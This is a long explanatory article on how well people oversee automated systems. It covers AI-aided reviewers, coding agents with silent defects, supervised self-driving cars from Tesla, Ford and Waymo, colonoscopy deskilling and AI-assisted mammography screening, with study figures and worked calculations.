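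*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a milder effect. People saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. So the answers helped little where people were most needed, but didn't make them less accurate. The study covered cases where the AI had low confidence, and the damage may be greater when a model is confidently wrong.

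The kind of help reviewers get may therefore matter more than whether they get any. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

Two checkers have correlated errors when they tend to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of a model's errors. The table shows what happens to 100 errors if the checkers miss them independently and, in brackets, if they always miss the same ones.

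| | Checker B catches it | Checker B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker A catches it** | 64 (80) | 16 (0) |
| **Checker A misses it** | 16 (0) | 4 (20) |

Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same errors, they will together still miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Testing them separately can't distinguish these cases, because each checker's own miss rate is the same in both.

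For anything in between, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m(1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of unaided committees and models, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. At those correlations, two checkers that each miss 20% would jointly miss about 11% and 14%.

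A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful. The unaided committees were less accurate overall than either model, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight test sets. AI help removed much of this advantage. The study's figures imply that the correlation between committee and model rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6 with suggested answers and 0.7 with subtasks. This made an aided committee about as redundant a check on the model as a second model would have been.

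### Taking agreement for confirmation

People can also misjudge how much a second opinion is worth. Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI has read the same X-ray in the same way and always agrees with the doctor, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

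*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, uses a model of yes-or-no decisions to examine whether this can make a person with AI help less accurate than the same person alone. In the model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, all equally informative, and they share some of those pieces. A person who neglects the overlap counts the shared pieces twice, which gives any misleading evidence among them twice the weight it should have.

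If the person holds h pieces, the AI holds a, and s are shared, the pair is as accurate as someone who holds this many separate pieces and weighs them correctly:

(h + a)² / (h + a + 2s)

For a person with ten pieces, the model gives these results:

| Pieces the AI holds | Pair's equivalent, if the person knows all of them | Pair's equivalent, if the person knows half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
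| 2 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

When the reviewer already has all of the AI's evidence, increasing that evidence from zero to four pieces makes the reviewer and AI perform worse together. When half of the AI's evidence is new to the reviewer, every increase helps. Amin and colleagues find the same dividing line for people who estimate a number. Even a weak AI helps them if less than half of its evidence overlaps with theirs.

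In Kong and colleagues' model, AI help does harm only under narrow conditions. A pair does worse than the person alone only if the overlap between the person and the AI is high and the AI is weaker than the person. If the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, making the AI stronger lowers the pair's accuracy only while the AI has less than a third as much evidence as the person. That could describe a specialist using an early diagnostic tool, but hardly an ordinary reviewer advised by a leading model. For strong models, the theory predicts that the pair keeps improving but falls behind the AI working alone, because the person combines the evidence badly.

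The theory also explains why a model's test score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. An AI that gets better at what its users already know will score higher but add little to their knowledge. Both papers show that if an AI learns by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool, the share of its evidence that users already have stays about the same as it improves. They recommend training AI to supply what people miss.

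### When people trust the AI too little

Kong and colleagues then applied their model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment with a much more favourable result. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence in each answer. They then saw a response from OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

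Workers erred mainly by trusting the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o's help they were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. When a worker's initial answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker followed GPT-4o in 70% of cases. If workers had weighed their own reliability against GPT-4o's, they would have followed it in about 92% of these cases, and accuracy would have been 2.6 points higher.

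Correlation neglect did little harm here because only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what workers knew, and the data ruled out complete neglect. Workers paired with GPT-4o, the better AI, were also right more often than those paired with Llama, who were right 79.5% of the time. This result counts against concluding from Shi and colleagues that reviewers should generally trust AI less, since more distrust would have led to more wrong answers on these questions.

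The estimate of "a quarter" probably overstates the distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over as many as 50 attempts, a figure no worker could see. Workers might have given the AI more weight if they had known how reliable it was on each question. But even without that information, they would have done better with GPT-4o by accepting its answer every time. With Llama, workers beat the calculated rule by 1.4 points, apparently because they could read and judge its reasoning.

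The two studies are compatible. GPT-4o was far more accurate than the ChatBench workers, so deferring to it was usually the right choice. Shi and colleagues chose test sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and their models were barely more accurate than the unaided committees. ChatBench workers also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected their independence but made them too reluctant to change their minds. People can trust an AI too little on average and still trust it too much when it is wrong. A general instruction to trust it more or less will fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

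### Programmers who felt sure

To tell the two kinds of case apart, reviewers need some sense of when they might be wrong, and AI can weaken that sense. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked hard questions and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated participants' willingness to decline to answer. Those with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether AI does more harm than good overall, but they do show that participants didn't become less confident when the AI misled them.

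Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. Each had six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the provided tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed those tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They still missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

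In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the tests provided, such as trying an example or asking the agent to check its work. But many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant.

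Errors in these checks were often correlated with errors in the work being checked. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well misunderstand it again when it reviews the code or writes tests for it. A pass then feels like independent confirmation, though it largely repeats the agent's first judgment.

The time participants spent on a defect was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. After they saw their results halfway through, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback.

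A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, a more reliable agent would give its users fewer reminders to be careful. The evidence is thin, since the 11 cases came from six people and some tasks were much harder than others. The study also had no group working without AI and didn't vary how good the agent was, so it can't show that a better agent leads people to miss more defects.

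## Drivers supervising cars that mostly drive themselves

Drivers who supervise a car's software have much less time to correct a mistake than the programmers and reviewers in these experiments, sometimes only a second or two. This software, called partial automation, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when it fails. The engineering body SAE International classifies it as Level 2. Tesla's Autopilot, its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2 systems. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, need no driver within their operating area.

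In a Level 2 car, the share of errors that get caught depends on the driver. Nobody inside a Level 4 car is responsible for correcting errors, so the car has to make very few.

### Google's test drivers

In 2013, Google tested a highway system that let employees take their hands off the wheel but required them to keep their eyes on the road. According to Business Insider, Google warned them that it would take the system away if cameras in the cars caught them breaking the rules. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that the cameras recorded people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. A couple of days after the nap, the company gave up on supervised driving and decided to build only cars that need no human help.

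John Krafcik, who became Waymo's chief executive in 2015, later said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The system was so advanced that they soon became too comfortable, and Krafcik concluded that improving it would make them trust it even more.

The videos came from one system, so they can't show that a worse one would have kept people more alert, and it's unclear from the news reports how many employees misbehaved or for how long. Waymo also had a commercial reason to tell the story, since its rivals were selling supervised systems. But these drivers knew that a camera was filming them and that they could lose access to the system, and some still stopped watching the road.

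A takeover alarm can help only with problems that the software detects. If the software misses a hazard, the driver has to notice it without an alert. Even a driver who responds to the alarm may be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes a hypothetical car that alerts its driver to take over once in 15,000 miles. Its owner would drive less than once a year, and only in situations too difficult for the software.

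### Attention after a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to partial automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo with the Level 2 system Pilot Assist while researchers recorded when they used electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel. At first, drivers did these things about as often with the system as without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to do them as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to Reagan in The Truth About Cars'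 *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), came closer to testing whether better software makes drivers less attentive. It applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine people. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist, in both the first two weeks and the last two. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, cites this study in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) as evidence that newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, lead to considerably more distraction. Reagan is more cautious, saying in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation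 systems* that the researchers couldn't be sure software changes explained the differences between groups. That caution seems right, given how few people were in each group.

The IIHS also followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot checks for hands on the wheel by sensing small turning forces, and these drivers triggered its first warning every 3.2 miles on average. Some drivers ignore such warnings for long periods. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and sensed the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

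Drivers' attention seems to depend on the system's design as well as its ability. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than people used to systems that share the steering. Systems that share the steering hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and the NTSB thinks this visible imprecision helps keep drivers engaged. A test of lane-keeping alone would therefore favour the system that makes drivers less attentive.

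IIHS (2024) doesn't settle whether the loss of attention causes more crashes. It compared BMW and Nissan cars that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and found no further reduction in crashes from partial automation. This result counts against carmakers' safety claims, but it doesn't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and drivers don't use partial automation all the time, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

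### Two crashes at night

The NTSB's 2026 report describes two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hands-free hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. In both cases, the car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered in either crash.

In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph. In the last five seconds, its driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and otherwise looked mostly at the car's central screen. Ford's monitoring camera triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. The driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, requires top-rated cars to warn drivers whose glances away add up to ten seconds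 in any thirty. That rule might have produced an earlier or more useful warning.

The driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and was probably using a phone. When investigators put another person in the same position, with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the monitoring system recorded a look at the phone as a look at the road.

Ford's Mach-E had done well in three organisations' tests of its emergency braking and collision warnings, but the fastest test with a stopped car ran at about 50 mph. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had also rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. However, Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at that speed the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and make the car brake for no reason.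 The owner's manual didn't mention this. Fewer false alarms make a car more pleasant and less likely to be hit from behind, but they also give drivers fewer reminders that the software can be wrong.

The NTSB concluded that over-reliance contributed to both crashes. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, went further at the hearing, saying that hands-free systems don't improve safety because people who use them often pay less attention (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). The report describes the benefits as "questionable", which fits the evidence better, because two investigations can show how inattention leads to a crash but not how often it does or how many crashes the software prevented.

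### Tesla's drivers

Tesla has changed its driver monitoring under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US. The agency began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit a series of emergency vehicles. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that improved how Autopilot detects and warns inattentive drivers. NHTSA has since opened another investigation into whether the update was enough.

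As FSD improved, however, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, talked of relaxing the rules. He told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD, and would look at the safety statistics over the next month or two. Reuters (2026) reports that Tesla had still not allowed it six months later. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that owners have got around the cabin camera with sunglasses or a folded banknote. A Tesla that detects a drowsy driver can display a message recommending staying focused "with FSD", although FSD needs an alert driver.

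Musk's reasoning is flawed because Tesla's crash statistics come from cars whose drivers are supposed to be watching. They don't measure how safe the cars would be if drivers were texting. Former employees told Reuters they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and drivers took over at the last second. If attentive drivers catch 95% of the software's dangerous errors and texting drivers would catch 80%, texting would quadruple the number of uncaught errors with the same software.

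Two recent federal investigations concern errors by FSD itself. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.9 million cars after 58 incidents in which Teslas ran red lights, drove in the wrong direction or broke other traffic laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). In March 2026, NHTSA escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. That investigation involves nine incidents, one of them fatal, and is at the last stage before NHTSA closes the case or seeks a recall.

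NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that 17 of them were from 2026, and that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited them in a letter asking the government to act.

If at least some of the sleepers are genuine, these videos show that Tesla's safeguards sometimes fail to keep drivers awake. (InsideEVs reports that one driver whom online viewers took to be asleep replied that her eyes were open.) The videos are little use for estimating how common this is, because most sleeping drivers probably go unfilmed and people looking for attention may post staged videos. The 17 videos from 2026 also don't show that the problem is growing, because the number of Teslas using FSD and people's interest in filming them may have grown.

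Crash reports to NHTSA have a similar problem. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of all carmakers' reports. But Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. Carmakers also don't have to report how many miles people drive with these systems, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports.

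Even telling whether the software was driving can be hard. After a Tesla crashed into a woman's Texas home and killed her in June 2026, the driver told the sheriff's office that driver assistance had been on. A Tesla executive replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (The Straits Times, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, 2026).

### How safe does Tesla say its cars are?

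In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla later revised its method and now claims the car is seven times safer, with about 85% fewer crashes. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing.

The largest error Reuters found is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are much less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the original comparison for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Tesla still uses the mismatched comparison for its newer figure, a sevenfold advantage. If the error there is about as large, the corrected advantage would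 be a little over twofold.

Other objections would further reduce Tesla's reported safety advantage. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on or had been switched off less than five seconds earlier, while the government's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Office of Senator Markey (2026) adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

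Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and according to Tesla's data they use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people crash four times per 10 million miles in towns and once per 10 million miles on highways, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of 2.5. Software that is exactly as safe as people on each kind of road, but does 80% of its miles on highways, would crash 1.6 times per 10 million miles, so it would look 36% safer without preventing any crashes.

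None of this shows that FSD makes driving more dangerous. Benedetti's threefold figure is consistent with a real benefit, though he said it doesn't establish one. Tesla's statistic usefully measures the car and driver together, as other road users encounter them, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a fact about the software.

Tesla also tracks miles between driver interventions, which is a riskier measure. A driver who doesn't notice an error doesn't intervene, so the figure can rise either because the software has improved or because drivers have stopped watching. Former employees told Reuters that it went up and down without consistently improving.

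### Cars with no driver to lose attention

Waymo's robotaxis now operate in 11 American metropolitan areas and were giving about 500,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2026. Passengers can nap or use their phones without making the car less safe. When a car gets stuck, it can stop somewhere safe and request guidance from remote staff, who don't drive it.

Waymo's crash statistics are easier to interpret than Tesla's because they don't depend on how carefully a customer was watching. The company compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same markets, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and counts the same kinds of crash for both, such as those that set off an airbag or cause a serious injury. The results, which it publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals, favour its cars. This is much better evidence than Tesla's, although it still comes from the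 company being judged. Crash rates also leave out some harms. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymos blocked emergency workers during a shooting, and argues that regulators should collect data on such incidents too.

The comparison between the companies doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver. Waymo's cars have more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and run only in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail. A supervised car built and run the same way might also do well. Removing the drivers from today's Level 2 cars would cause many more crashes, because even inattentive drivers catch some errors.

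### The dangerous middle

These findings suggest that risk could rise and then fall as driving software improves, much as errors do in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Software | Dangerous errors per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Good | 100 | 97% | 3 |
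| Very good | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Good enough to need no driver | 0.5 | No driver | 0.5 |

With the crude software, the driver has to correct an error every thousand miles and stays alert. The good software makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver misses 3% of them instead of 0.1%, so crashes triple. The very good software is safer than the good software but less safe than the crude software. It can't drive alone, because without a driver it would crash ten times per million miles.

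Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, described this middle stage from experience. He had used FSD for about three years when his Tesla started behaving oddly in a turn and hit a wall as he tried to take over. In an article quoted on DSHR's Blog, he wrote that a machine that constantly fails "keeps you sharp", but one that works almost perfectly is dangerous. Krikorian had overseen the training of people to intervene in self-driving cars, so he didn't crash because he was unaware of the problem.

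The evidence for the first half of the curve is incomplete. Drivers clearly pay less attention as they get used to partial automation, but no study described here measured crash rates across successive versions of the same system, and the BMW and Nissan comparison found no increase in crashes. Tesla could probably test the idea by comparing versions of FSD on similar roads with similar drivers, but it keeps the underlying crash data secret.

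The height of the peak depends on more than software quality. Better monitoring can raise the share of errors that drivers catch, and automatic braking can reduce the harm from those they miss. Google avoided the middle by limiting where its cars could drive until they could drive there without supervision. Tesla sold supervised software for use almost anywhere, so many more people could use it, but their safety depended on how well they watched it.

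## Doctors working with AI that detects disease

Doctors who use AI sometimes have to work without it because the software crashes, they are at a hospital that hasn't bought it, or a patient has something it can't recognise. If their own skills have faded in the meantime, they may then do worse than they did before they had the tool. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and a study of colonoscopy provides some evidence of it in medicine.

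In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detectors mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without a detector, before and after they had started using one. The share of these procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

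The procedures took place between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022 in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. The centres had joined a randomised trial. From late November or December, the detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the 19 doctors still worked without it about half the time. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

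### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the detector, so anything else that changed over the winter could have lowered the rate. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they might just have changed their habits. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained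 after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Results from the days with the detector on also suggest that something other than lost skill may have lowered the detection rate. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, about three points below their rate before they had any AI, though that gap could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, detectors raised the rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish doctors had lost six points of unaided detection and the detector had added eight, they should have reached about 30%. A heavier schedule or a different mix of patients would have lowered the rate on all days, with or without the detector. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of detectors because the doctors in them have already become worse at working unaided, and the Polish data fit either explanation.

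About two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest at the start. If some doctors had an unusually good autumn, their return to normal would look like lost skill.

It is also unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per procedure in both periods, and cancer in six procedures before and eight after. But the numbers are so small that detection of advanced adenomas could have fallen by almost half without the study showing it.

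Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention, for example from searching each image to making sure they had seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That seems too relaxed given the Polish results, since the doctors found fewer adenomas on days without the detector, whatever they were attending to instead. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

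### Lost skill or a temporary habit?

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether doctors do worse after they stop using a detector. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors worked first without a detector, then with one, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

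| | Before | With detector | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The detector helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before having it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after they lost the detector than before they had it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, but it includes a fall half that size.

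Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the detector, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors might search less actively while they regularly use a detector, then recover once they stop. That would be a lapse in vigilance rather than a loss of skill. However, the experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the detector, so they may never have relied on it enough to be affected.

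Other follow-up evidence is also fairly reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), a three-year study of 53 doctors found that those with high detection rates kept improving in procedures without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. HMP Global Learning Network reports conference findings that 0.11% of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% before it. Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison and has the same weakness, though its result points the other way.

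### How much downtime would cancel the benefit?

If the detector did cause the fall in detection in Poland, the reason may be that doctors started waiting for its marks and searching less themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used a detector. While the detector is on, doctors still find more growths, because it points out ones they would have missed. But searching less would do harm when the detector is off, breaks down or meets something it can't recognise.

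Let g be the gain in detection while the tool is on and L the loss while it is off, both compared with doctors before they had AI. If the tool is missing from a share u of procedures, the average change in detection is

(1 − u) × g − u × L

The benefit disappears when u = g/(g + L). With the Polish loss of 6.0 points as L, that value of u depends on the gain assumed for g.

| Assumed detection rate with the tool on | Change from 28.4% | Share of procedures without the tool that cancels the benefit |
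|---|---|---|
| 36.5% (8.1 points above the old rate) | +8.1 | 57% |
| 30.5% (8.1 points above the reduced rate of 22.4%) | +2.1 | 26% |
| 25.3% (the rate in Poland) | −3.1 | None, because there is no benefit to cancel |

The middle row is the natural assumption if doctors in the randomised trials had also become worse at working unaided. Even then, the tool would have to be missing from about a quarter of procedures. Ordinary breakdowns are much rarer. In the Swedish trial described below, a software failure kept the AI from analysing 342 of 53,052 scans, or 0.6%. The risk is greater for doctors who have the tool at one hospital but not at another.

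A more reliable tool could make each outage worse, because doctors would get less practice without it. But if the tool is unavailable for only 1% of procedures, a gain of one percentage point in detection while it is on offsets an additional loss of up to 99 points while it is off. A better detector would therefore nearly always raise the average detection rate, even if patients seen during an outage fared much worse.

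This calculation is of little use for unfamiliar cases. The 8.1 points already account for the detectors' ordinary misses, but only for the kinds of patients and growths in those trials. The Polish study didn't count sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot. Budzyń and colleagues agree with their critics that the loss could be larger for these lesions.

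### When the AI is on but wrong

Doctors can also miss disease because a working AI misleads them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

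| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may come from correct suggestions helping, since the comparison isn't with unaided readings. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, adds that the researchers made up the suggestions, that the error rate was far higher than for systems in clinical use, and that no patient's health was at stake. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in practice.

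*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, 2026) describes a later experiment with a commercial product, in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these images slightly less. But when the AI marked something harmless, they were right more often than they had been unaided (39% against 21%). A false mark at least makes a reader look at the spot, which a missing mark does not.

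The researchers had deliberately included many AI failures in the test, so the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. If it missed 10% of cancers in practice, a 32-point fall in readers' detection rate on those cancers would lower their overall rate by 3.2 points. A rise of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset that loss.

Warning doctors about such errors may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

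### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can make such a system safer comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in southwest Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI determined how many radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and results from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

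| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) than radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives (healthy women called back for more tests). Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

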